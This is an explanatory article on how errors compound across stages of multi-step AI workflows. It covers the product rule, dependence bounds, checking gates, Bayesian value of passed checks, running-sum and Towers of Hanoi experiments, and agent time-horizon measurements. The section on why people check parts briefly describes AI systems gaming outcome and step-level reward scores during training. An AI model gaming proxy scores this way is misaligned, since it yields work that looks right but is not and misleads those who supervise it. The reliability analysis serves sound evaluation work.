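# Checking multi-step AI workflows by their parts, and how errors compound across stages

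## How errors multiply along a chain and what checking one stage shows

An AI workflow is a series of calls to AI models and ordinary software tools in which later calls use the output of earlier ones. A person may fix the series in advance, or an AI agent may choose each call as it goes. People can check the result directly, or they can check the parts and infer from them whether the result is right. That inference uses simple arithmetic that engineers first worked out for missiles, and it depends on conditions that AI workflows often fail to meet.

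Suppose a small workflow is used to find how much a company's average pay per employee changed between 2023 and 2025. One model call searches for the company's annual reports. Another extracts the wage bill and headcount for each year, code calculates the change, a third call writes a paragraph about it, and a fourth reviews and edits the paragraph. The five stages are search, extract, calculate, write and review, each with its own input and output. A handoff is the point where one stage's output becomes the next stage's input. A stage can contain several steps, which are the smallest units of work counted. For example, extracting takes one step to find the right table and another to copy the figure. If every stage has two steps, the workflow has ten steps in total.

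The step error rate is the chance that a step goes wrong when its input is correct. End-to-end success is the chance that the final output, here the edited paragraph, is correct. A component check tests one stage's output instead of the final paragraph, for example by comparing the extracted headcount with the page it came from.

Later stages mostly use their input without checking it, so an error in a handoff can pass into their outputs. This is called propagation. *Maat* (2026), a paper on checking what AI agents pass to one another, builds its test cases around this pattern. For example, an invented discount leads to a wrong invoice, and a wrong insurance amount leads to a payout with a formal explanation attached.

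### Why people check the parts

Many questions have no known answer to check a result against. This problem was central to a 2022 argument by Ought, the research organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, about how to train and supervise AI systems. Under outcome supervision, people score the final result and optimise the whole system towards that score. Under process supervision, they break the task into pieces that a human can understand and supervise the reasoning steps directly. Ought wrote that gathering outcome data for a policy decision, or for a forecast of a vaccine's effects over decades, is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". People already trust some things because of the process alone. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan and used well-understood modules, even though they had no track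 record of similar telescopes to rely on.

Ought's other reason for supervising steps was that systems can game scores on final results. Such a score is a proxy, and a capable enough system trained to raise it will eventually do so in a way its designers would hate. But scores on individual steps can be gamed too. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, points out that these scores usually come from learned models, which can be biased and which a system can exploit during training; a trustworthy test of the final answer, where one exists, is harder to fool.

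Ought also raised a practical objection to its own approach. Training the whole system end to end will almost always do better on any single metric, but it erodes the separate meaning of the components. A commenter on Ought's post doubted that people running a real product would resist the pressure to train this way. The objection also applies to component checks, since a check on the extract stage makes sense only while that stage's job is still to extract.

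The first evidence came from mathematics, where it is comparatively easy to mark a step right or wrong. In 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback*. OpenAI later found that a model trained on step-by-step labels judged solutions much more reliably than one trained on final answers, though its *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* said it was unknown how far the result would apply beyond mathematics.

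Even where someone could judge the whole, doing so may take hours, while checking a single figure takes a minute. The fault may also become visible too late. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent AI systems. In the 88 runs from their main collection, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the end, but agents acted on it in 7. A language model annotated the runs, and no study measured its agreement with human annotators, so the exact shares deserve some caution. Separate human labels support the pattern of early faults and late symptoms. In 59% of the runs that had them, they put the decisive mistake within one step of where the model had placed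 it.

A final test also gives little information about where a fault began. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) treats factory lines and AI reasoning chains as the same problem. It models each stage as blurring the difference between good and bad earlier work, and proves that in this model the link between an early step and the final result weakens exponentially with the number of stages between them. In a worked example of a 50-stage semiconductor process, 10,000 test wafers let the manufacturer judge stages up to about 47 steps back, so the line needs at least one inspection in the middle. Emadi also gives reasons against relying on inspections. Some components can be tested only after assembly, and a proof step that looks odd by itself may be fine in context.

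### The product rule

Engineers met the problem in series systems, which work only if every part works. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, recount that the first ten German V-1 missiles all failed, exploding on the launching pad or coming down in the English Channel, despite their builders' attempts to provide high-quality parts. The mathematician Robert Lusser, whom the team brought in as a consultant, derived the rule that the reliability of such a system equals the product of the reliabilities of its parts. (The reliability handbook of the DoD, the US Department of Defense, credits the underlying theory to Eric Pieruschka.)

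The derivation is short. Suppose each of the ten steps in the pay workflow goes right 95% of the time. Out of 100 runs, 95 survive the first step. If those 95 runs are no more and no less prone to an error at the second step than any others, 95% of them survive it too, which leaves about 90. Every further step keeps 95% of what remains. With n steps and a success rate of p at each,

end-to-end success = pⁿ

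and 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60. Four runs in ten go wrong somewhere, although every step taken alone looks rather good.

The rule is more useful in reverse, for finding how reliable each step must be. For a ten-step workflow to succeed 99% of the time, each step needs a success rate of 0.99^(1/10), or about 99.9%. That allows one error per thousand runs of a step, compared with fifty in the original workflow. When errors are rare, the chance that the whole workflow fails is roughly the number of steps times the error rate per step, here 10 × 0.1% = 1%.

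*GraphFlow* (2026) applies the rule to a measured rate. Calls from its clinical workflows to outside systems succeeded 97.08% of the time, so a workflow with five such calls would succeed about 86% of the time, and one with ten about 74%. According to the paper, the true rates could be higher or lower, because a shared outage can make several calls fail at once, while retries and human staff can recover others.

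Average accuracy per step hides how often the whole process fails. If a process has 100 steps that are each 99% accurate, a dashboard of component scores would show 99%. As Emadi notes, such a process gets 99 steps right on average, but gets all 100 right only about 37% of the time.

The rule assumes that errors are independent (one error does not change the chance of another), that every step has the same error rate, and that every error ruins the final output because nothing later repairs it.

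### Without independence

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show how badly the product can miss with two steps and one coin. Let both steps succeed when the coin lands heads and both fail on tails. Each succeeds half the time, so the product is a quarter, but the pair succeeds half the time. Now let the first step succeed on heads and the second on tails. The product is still a quarter, and the pair never succeeds. In general, for two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their successes,

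chance that both succeed = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For longer chains, correlations between pairs no longer settle the answer, but the individual success rates still fence it in.

End-to-end success cannot exceed 95%, the success rate of the weakest step, because a run succeeds only if all ten steps go right. It reaches 95% if every step fails on the same 5% of runs, perhaps because some companies publish reports that no model in the chain can read.

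For the lower limit, imagine the errors spread out as wastefully as possible, never two in the same run. Each step then spoils its own 5% of runs, ten steps spoil 50%, and 50% remain. Overlapping errors can only leave more. So for any pattern of dependence, with eᵢ for the error rate of step i and pᵢ for its success rate,

1 − (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) ≤ end-to-end success ≤ the smallest pᵢ

and ten steps at 95% can give anything from 50% to 95%. The independent answer, 60%, sits near the bottom of that range. Dependence has much more room to help than to hurt. At twenty steps the lower limit has fallen to zero, and the sum of errors guarantees nothing.

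Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the chain's exact success rate, even when errors at different steps are dependent, if each step's rate is measured only among runs in which every earlier step succeeded. In the worst case above, 55 of 100 runs are still error-free when they reach the tenth step, which introduces errors into 5 of them. Its error rate among those runs is therefore 9%, and the product of all ten success rates is 50%. In the best case, the first step has an error rate of 5% and the others have a rate of zero, so the product is 95%.

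A stage's score from a standalone test belongs in the formula only if the test cases resemble what the earlier stages actually deliver. An extract stage that scores 95% on tidy tables may do much worse on the scanned pages that the search stage sends it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states formally that a bound that holds on average over standalone inputs need not hold for the states that earlier stages produce.

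Few measurements show whether success at one stage makes success at the next more or less likely in practice. Lin and colleagues studied ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in which an agent acts, sees what happened and acts again. In both models they tested, success at one step was associated with success at earlier steps, and the plain product of the step success rates underestimated the chain's reliability at every length beyond a few steps. In simpler chains of questions, they found only a slight link, in one of four conditions. I would not rely on a single environment for the direction of the effect, but the result suggests that the plain product can underestimate reliability as well as overestimate it.

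### When steps differ

When steps have different success rates, the workflow's success rate is the product of those rates, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Averaging unequal rates first overestimates it. For example, nine perfect steps and one that works half the time average 95%, which would imply 60% success over ten steps, but the workflow succeeds only 50% of the time. Guglielmone Nemi's *Reducing Error Compounding in GenAI Systems* (2026), a practitioner's blog post with invented figures, applies the same arithmetic to workflow design. Four model calls at 95% each give about 81%. Replacing the middle two with ordinary code at 98% and 97%, and assuming 96% for the last call, raises the total to about 87%.

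A larger dispute hangs on this assumption. In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that language models are doomed on long outputs, because a small chance of error at every token (a word or piece of a word) compounds towards certain failure. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, answer that tokens are nothing like equal. Around one in ten depends on distant context, they argue, and the rest become easier as text accumulates. With k key tokens among n, their model is

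success ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key and e_non are the error rates of key and other tokens. The unevenness does no good by itself, as the averaging example shows. What rescues long outputs in this model is that k grows more slowly than n, and that the error rate on ordinary tokens shrinks towards zero. Arbuzov and colleagues pieced the model together from other people's results and have not measured its three quantities on one benchmark. It also helps a workflow less than a text. Someone who has already cut the pay workflow down to five necessary stages has few unimportant ones left.

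Error rates can also change within a run. Wang and colleagues review experiments in which models became less accurate after researchers planted errors in their earlier output.

### When errors wash out or get corrected

Some errors do not affect the final answer. The extract stage might misread the company's revenue, which the pay calculation does not use. If only half of all errors reach the final output, the effective error rate drops from 5% to 2.5% per step, and a ten-step chain succeeds about 78% of the time (0.975¹⁰). In general, the success rate over n steps is (1 − em)ⁿ, where e is the error rate per step and m is the share of errors that reach the final output.

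A gate is a component check at a handoff that can stop or correct an error before the next stage uses it. Its catch rate is the share of real errors it flags. If each of ten steps has a 5% error rate, a gate after every step catches 80% of errors, and every caught error is repaired perfectly, then 1% of steps still pass on an error and the workflow's success rate is 0.99¹⁰, about 90%. With perfect repair, the general formula is (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ, where e is the error rate per step, c is the catch rate and n is the number of steps.

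Real gates also flag good work. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a fuller formula for the success rate of a step with a gate behind it:

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Here f is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct items that the gate flags; b is the chance that "correcting" a correct item breaks it; and r is the chance that a caught error gets fixed. The gate helps only if (1 − p)cr is larger than pfb. When p is high, correct steps far outnumber wrong ones, so even a modest false-alarm rate can introduce more errors than the gate fixes. If the gate still catches 80% of errors and fixes all of those, but also flags 10% of correct outputs and breaks half of the ones it flags, each step succeeds 94.25% of the time. The ten-step workflow then succeeds 55% of the time, compared with 60% with no gates.

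Dastidar tested a product of the company Leni with Leni's own team and measured these quantities on 400 spreadsheet tasks. The gate recalculated each workbook with separate software, and a small, separately trained model compared the values with the task. The gate caught about 20% of errors and fixed about 75% of those, and no false alarm made a result worse. At those rates, success in the ten-step example would rise from 60% to about 65%. The measured gain in the product was also small, at 6 rescued tasks, or 1.5 percentage points. In a preliminary trial where the model that wrote the workbook also did the comparison, rescues fell from 6 to 2. The review stage in the pay workflow may have the same weakness if one model both writes and reviews the paragraph.

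Workflows can also recover without a gate. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and found that every model tested corrected some of them, including models not advertised as trained to do so. All but one still lost meaningful accuracy. In 34 of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents responded to trouble, usually by retrying or replanning, but no response fully removed the wrong belief. Because these were all failed runs, they can't show how often agents repair errors.

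The value of repairing errors depends on the length of the chain, which Wang and colleagues illustrate with a small model. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, while a run carrying an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently and a chance r of recovering. With no recovery, about 5% of runs are clean after 100 steps. With r at 25%, about 60% are. The parameters are illustrative, but this large increase comes entirely from recovery, since the rate at which errors enter is the same in both cases.

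### What a passed check is worth

The gates described so far change the output. Often, though, a check changes only what people believe about the output. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of that change.

Suppose the extract stage is right 90% of the time, and a check on it has an 80% catch rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. Of 1,000 outputs, 900 are correct, and 810 of those pass. The other 100 are wrong, and 20 slip through. That makes 830 passes, 810 of them deserved, so a pass raises confidence from 90% to about 98%. With the same letters as before,

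chance correct after a pass = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

A pass on the same check gives less assurance when the stage is less reliable. If the stage is right only half the time, a pass raises confidence in its output from 50% to 82%. A check that catches only 20% of errors adds little confidence at any stage, since even with no false alarms a pass raises it from 90% to about 92%. A flag is also weaker evidence of an error than it seems, because 90 of the 170 outputs that the better check flags are correct.

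The product rule then has to be applied again, this time to the chance that each stage is correct given that it passed its check. If all five stages of the pay workflow are right 90% of the time and each gets the better check, a run that passes every check is fully correct about 89% of the time, against 59% for an unchecked run. Only about 39% of runs would pass every check. These figures again assume independence, now between checks as well as stages. Two checkers that miss the same errors pass the same wrong outputs, so the second pass adds little evidence that the output is correct.

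Measuring a catch rate requires outputs already known to be wrong. It also requires deciding what counts as wrong, and the arithmetic can't help with that decision. A check measures what its builders designed it to measure, which may differ from what the final output needs. *Maat* separates the structure of a message from the rules it has to obey. For example, an invoice can have every field filled in and correctly formatted but still contain a price that the contract forbids. A format check that catches 100% of bad formats would still pass that invoice.

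Checking each step can miss failures in which no single step is wrong. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to judge whole solutions and then tested whether they could locate the first error. They improved less, and less evenly, on agents' work than on mathematics. The paper's explanation is that agents often fail because of a missing action or too little evidence, which leaves no visible step clearly invalid. A verifier may also check the right property but for the wrong task. Wang and colleagues recorded a faulty verification in 44 runs, 6 of which had begun with a corrupted handoff, so the agents answering the question never received the real one.

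A single error in the search stage could make the pay workflow give an answer for the wrong year, even if every stage passed its check. The search stage might return the 2024 report instead of the 2025 one, and it would still pass if its check only tests whether the document is an annual report from the right company. The later stages would pass too, because the extracted figures match the table in that report, the division is correct, and the paragraph is well written and reports the result accurately.

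## A running sum: does the error rate per step stay constant?

The product rule can predict a long chain's success rate from that of one step only if the rate per step stays constant. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task so easy that most models almost never fail its first step.

The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At every turn it receives one or more words, looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total and reports the new total. In the paper's example, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, so the first total is 57. The next two words, "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), bring the total to −39. The dictionary supplies all the knowledge and the list of words supplies the plan, so the model can only make errors in execution.

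Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the model updates the total correctly at a given step, even if the total it started from was wrong. A model that reports 58 instead of 57, and then correctly subtracts 96 to reach −38, has made one mistake. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake up to that step. Horizon length is the first step at which task accuracy drops below a chosen level s, usually 50%.

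### Why small gains lengthen tasks so much

If step accuracy is a constant p and the product rule's other assumptions hold, task accuracy after H steps is pᴴ. Setting this equal to s and taking logarithms of both sides gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has a 50% chance of finishing about 69 steps without a mistake (−0.693 divided by −0.01005). At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing about 693.

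When p is close to 1, ln(p) is almost exactly minus the error rate, so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon. Raising p from 90% to 91% adds less than one step to the horizon, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds about 35, because the second change removes half of the remaining errors. If a series of models scored 98%, 99% and 99.5% on a test made of single questions, progress would appear to be slowing, even though the length of task they can finish would double each time. This apparent slowdown is the illusion in the paper's title.

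Yann LeCun drew the opposite conclusion from the same curve, arguing that long outputs are doomed. He presented the argument in a debate at New York University in March 2023, with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (an autoregressive model writes one token at a time, each conditioned on the text so far). He assumed that every token has the same small chance of taking the text outside the set of acceptable answers, and that nothing brings it back.

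The mathematics is correct, but the length at which text goes wrong depends on the error rate. With one error per 100 tokens, the chance of at least one error reaches 50% after 69 tokens, or a few sentences, while with one per 100,000 it takes about 69,000 tokens, the length of a short book. The argument therefore works only if the error rate can't keep falling and a text that has gone wrong stays wrong.

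### A near-perfect first step

Sinha and colleagues ran the task on two families of open-weight models, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion), with 100 runs per model and one word per turn. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

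If the error rate is constant, a horizon of 15 turns implies an accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, well below what those first turns suggested. Part of the difference may be that the first turn is easier than the rest, since adding a number to zero takes only a lookup. Larger models lasted noticeably more turns, although several smaller ones had started just as well.

The paper also tested the operations separately. Models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers, even over long runs. Their accuracy fell slowly when they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Separate checks on lookup and addition would therefore both pass, and multiplying the two scores would predict a far longer horizon than the models had, because neither check covers keeping a total while doing something else.

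### Planting mistakes in the history

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Longer conversations might be harder regardless of content, or the models might be reacting to their own earlier mistakes. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a set in which a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, so length causes some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, although the conversation was no longer. In the paper, this second effect is called self-conditioning. A plausible cause is that models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a column of wrong answers is most likely to continue with another wrong answer.

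Increasing model size solved only the first problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was clean, but still got worse as the planted errors increased. Thinking models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, behaved differently. Qwen3 with thinking switched on kept its accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern, or they may benefit because the software removes their old reasoning from the history. Ordinary step-by-step prompting did not stop planted errors from lowering Gemma3's accuracy.

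Self-conditioning explains less about horizon length than it may seem to, because task accuracy counts only runs without a mistake, and those runs contain no errors for the model to copy. Qwen3-32B's task accuracy must have dropped below 50% for other reasons. Self-conditioning adds errors only after the first mistake, when the run has already failed. These extra errors pull average step accuracy below the step accuracy of runs that are still error-free, so multiplying the averages together underestimates end-to-end success.

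Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that about 48% of failures in ALFWorld's household tasks resembled it, as did 33% in a simulated web shop and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. A typical case was an agent that kept rewording the same search and paging through irrelevant results. Sinha and colleagues concede that such judgements are subjective, so they rely on the running sum for their main evidence.

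One remedy, asking models to recheck the total at every turn, helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text filled its context window sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The thinking versions of Qwen3 gained almost nothing, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the recheck. A second remedy, showing the model only its most recent turns, worked much better because the latest total contains everything the next step needs. This is rarely true of other tasks. In the pay workflow, for example, the writing stage might need a footnote that came up much earlier, in the search stage. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) generalizes this idea by having the model compress its history into summaries so that it keeps behaving as it does with a short context.

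### Longer chains and newer models

Another experiment measured how many words a model could add up in a single answer while being right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 could add up no more than six. Among the thinking models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the constant-rate formula held, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

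That number calls for caution because a list of numbers can in theory be added in parallel, so a future model might learn to add them without taking 2,000 steps in order. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a chain of matrix multiplications, which computer scientists generally believe can't be shortened in the same way. The pattern was similar. Models that answered directly could not multiply even two matrices, and models that reasoned first did substantially better.

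Later studies support the finding about keeping a total. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) inserted blocks of text into the context of the same range of Qwen3 models. The blocks disrupted a counter that the models had to write down and read back at every step far more than they disrupted the handling of the current item. The difficulty can be overcome, though. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a file, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. A model with 99% accuracy per call would complete such a chain without an error about 14% of the time. The paper's method made the arithmetic reliable by repeating each basic operation and comparing the answers.

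Newer frontier models still lose accuracy as chains get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D worlds in which each mechanical event has to trigger the next. At 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 (running in the coding tool Claude Code) scored roughly a fifth of what they scored on short chains. GPT-6 Astra held up best when it ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, so a decay curve measured with one set of surrounding software may not apply to the same model in another. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, also finds that execution increasingly depends on the software that organises the work and handles recovery, but adds that this software's contribution is hard to separate from the model's.

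Training a model to do single steps better may also not help it complete longer chains. In *h1* (2025), a model trained only on single school-maths problems solved 86.8% of the shortest tasks and none of the longest. *h1* concludes that models also need training on long chains, because some of the skills required are only used there.

### Do real tasks follow the curve?

Sinha and colleagues say progress on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. A real agent chooses among many possible actions, and several plans may be correct, while the running sum has only one correct path. Their task accuracy measure also gives no credit for correcting a mistake, and they chose a wide range of numbers partly so that a wrong total would rarely become right by luck.

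The best-known data on real tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its method. METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits an S-shaped curve relating the agents' success rate to the time people take. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty, and agents typically finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do.

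In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the time horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate, which is wide because METR's task suite contained few tasks hard enough to test the model. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

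METR added longer tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed doubling times by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

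The running-sum formula has a close relative in these data. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning a fixed chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. As Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, put it, each agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance. With t for the human time and h for the 50% horizon,

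success rate = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. It would reach 80% reliability on tasks of up to 19 minutes and 99% on tasks of up to 52 seconds. The curve fitted METR's early data reasonably well. A natural explanation was that longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any of them ruins the result.

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after a re-analysis of METR's data allowed the hazard to change with task length. The new curve adds one parameter, k:

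success rate = 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ)

With k = 1 this is the old formula, and with k below 1 the hazard declines as the task goes on. Every model came out below 1. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reported, AI agents cluster around 0.6 and people are at about 0.37. For three agents or people with the same one-hour horizon, the formula gives these success rates:

| Length of task | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 0.6 (typical AI agent) | k = 0.37 (people) |
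|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

The agents are therefore better at long tasks than the constant rate implies, and worse at short ones. At k = 0.6, the longest task that the agent completes with 99% reliability falls from 52 seconds to about 3. That figure is uncertain, because METR's S-shaped curve fits the data slightly better than Ord's new one and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. METR (2026) notes that its curve has too few parameters to fit the top and bottom separately, so even the 80% horizon partly reflects results on harder tasks. A 50% horizon is therefore not enough to determine whether a stage will work 99 times out of 100.

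The declining hazard does not necessarily contradict the running sum, where accuracy fell as runs went on. METR's success rates come from comparing tasks of different lengths and don't show when in a run an agent failed. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same decline even if the agent doesn't improve as it works. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of four hours for some agent and the other half 15 minutes. The agent succeeds on 45% of one-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, it would succeed on 4% of four-hour tasks, but the actual rate is 25%, almost entirely from the easier tasks.

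METR's data do look mixed in this way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave varying results on the rest. If every run faced the same independent risk per minute, far more tasks would show varying results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks hardly got harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Under a constant hazard, a 30-minute task would be 15 times as risky as a 2-minute one. Human minutes therefore seem to be a poor measure of how many steps an AI system can fail at.

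### When mistakes can be repaired

Recovery changes the shape of the curve as well as its steepness. Suppose a correct piece of work goes wrong with probability e at each step, and a wrong one returns to being correct with probability r. The chance that it is correct after n steps is

r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

Without recovery, the probability that a run is still correct after n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the error rate per step. At an error rate of 1%, 37% of runs are correct after 100 steps and almost none after 1,000. If agents repair 5% of wrong states at each step, about 83% are correct after 100 steps and still 83% after 1,000. The share holds steady because, in 1,000 runs, about 8 of the 833 correct ones go wrong at each step and about 8 of the 167 wrong ones recover. More steps then make no difference, and the share of correct runs depends on the ratio of the repair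 rate to the error rate.

The second claim that LeCun's argument needed, that the error rate per step stays constant, is false for many software tasks. When a program crashes, the agent can see that something is wrong and try again. METR's original paper attributed the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Cutting work into isolated steps can take that ability away, which *LEAD* (2026) calls the no-recovery bottleneck. On a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, strict decomposition failed beyond size 11, while o4-mini reached size 13 with the method *LEAD* designed to get around the bottleneck.

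Recovering from an error requires some sign that it has occurred, and METR's tasks make such signs unusually easy to provide because software can score them automatically. Results look much worse on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff rated none of the evaluations AI models designed for them as useful, though newer models had come closer to the required standard within a year. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared METR-style horizons at 80% success with OpenAI's and Google's measurements of their own internal work. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Missing feedback may explain part of that gap, but real work also differs from test tasks in how much context it needs and how clearly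 it is specified.

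## A million-move puzzle: voting on every step

Many tasks give no sign that a step has gone wrong. Doing the step several times and comparing the answers can reveal an error, because if two answers differ, at least one is wrong. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER on this idea. It made 1,048,575 moves in a puzzle without an error, using a small model that gets roughly one move in a thousand wrong.

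The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi. A stack of disks of different sizes sits on the first of three pegs. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. Models that write out the whole solution in one go fail long before twenty disks. In tests reported in *Lost in Context* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every puzzle with up to five disks, 55% of those with eight, 16% with ten and 2% with twelve.

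### How MAKER works

MAKER makes a separate model call for every move. Each call gets the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't move it. Software then passes the new position to the next call.

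No call includes the history of the game, so the model's input stays short. In Meyerson and colleagues' tests, the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks, whereas accuracy in the running-sum experiment fell as the history grew. But splitting the task this way also creates over a million chances to fail, and at one error per thousand moves, a perfect run would practically never happen.

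The second part of MAKER is a vote on every move. The system samples answers until one of them leads every other by k votes. If k is 3, a score of 3–0 settles the move but 3–1 does not. Answers count as votes for the same candidate only if they match exactly.

Finally, MAKER throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, and samples again. The format check also requires each of the 20 disks to appear exactly once in the new position.

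### The chance that the right answer wins

Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same. This is the worst case for voting, because different wrong answers would split their votes. With k = 2, the right answer can win with the sequence right, wrong, right, right, which has probability p³(1 − p). Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)³p. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))² times as likely as the second.

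The same holds for every possible sequence. The winner always has exactly k more votes than the loser, so a win for the right answer is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the mirror-image win for the wrong one. One of the two must win eventually, which gives

chance that the right answer wins a step = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of a perfect run over s steps is this number to the power of s. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the results for the 20-disk puzzle are:

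| Lead required (k) | Chance that a move goes wrong | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by about 99. A task 99 times as long therefore needs a lead only one vote larger, and in general the lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a chance t of a perfect run, the smallest sufficient k is

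k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up.

For a 90% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, k has to be 3 if the model is right 99.9% of the time, 4 at 99% and 8 at 90%.

The number of votes needed also grows slowly. Each vote raises the right answer's lead by one with probability p and lowers it by one with probability 1 − p, so the lead grows by 2p − 1 per vote on average. Reaching a lead of k therefore takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. With p = 99% and k = 4, that is just over four votes per move. The total number of votes is then proportional to s × ln(s), where s is the number of steps.

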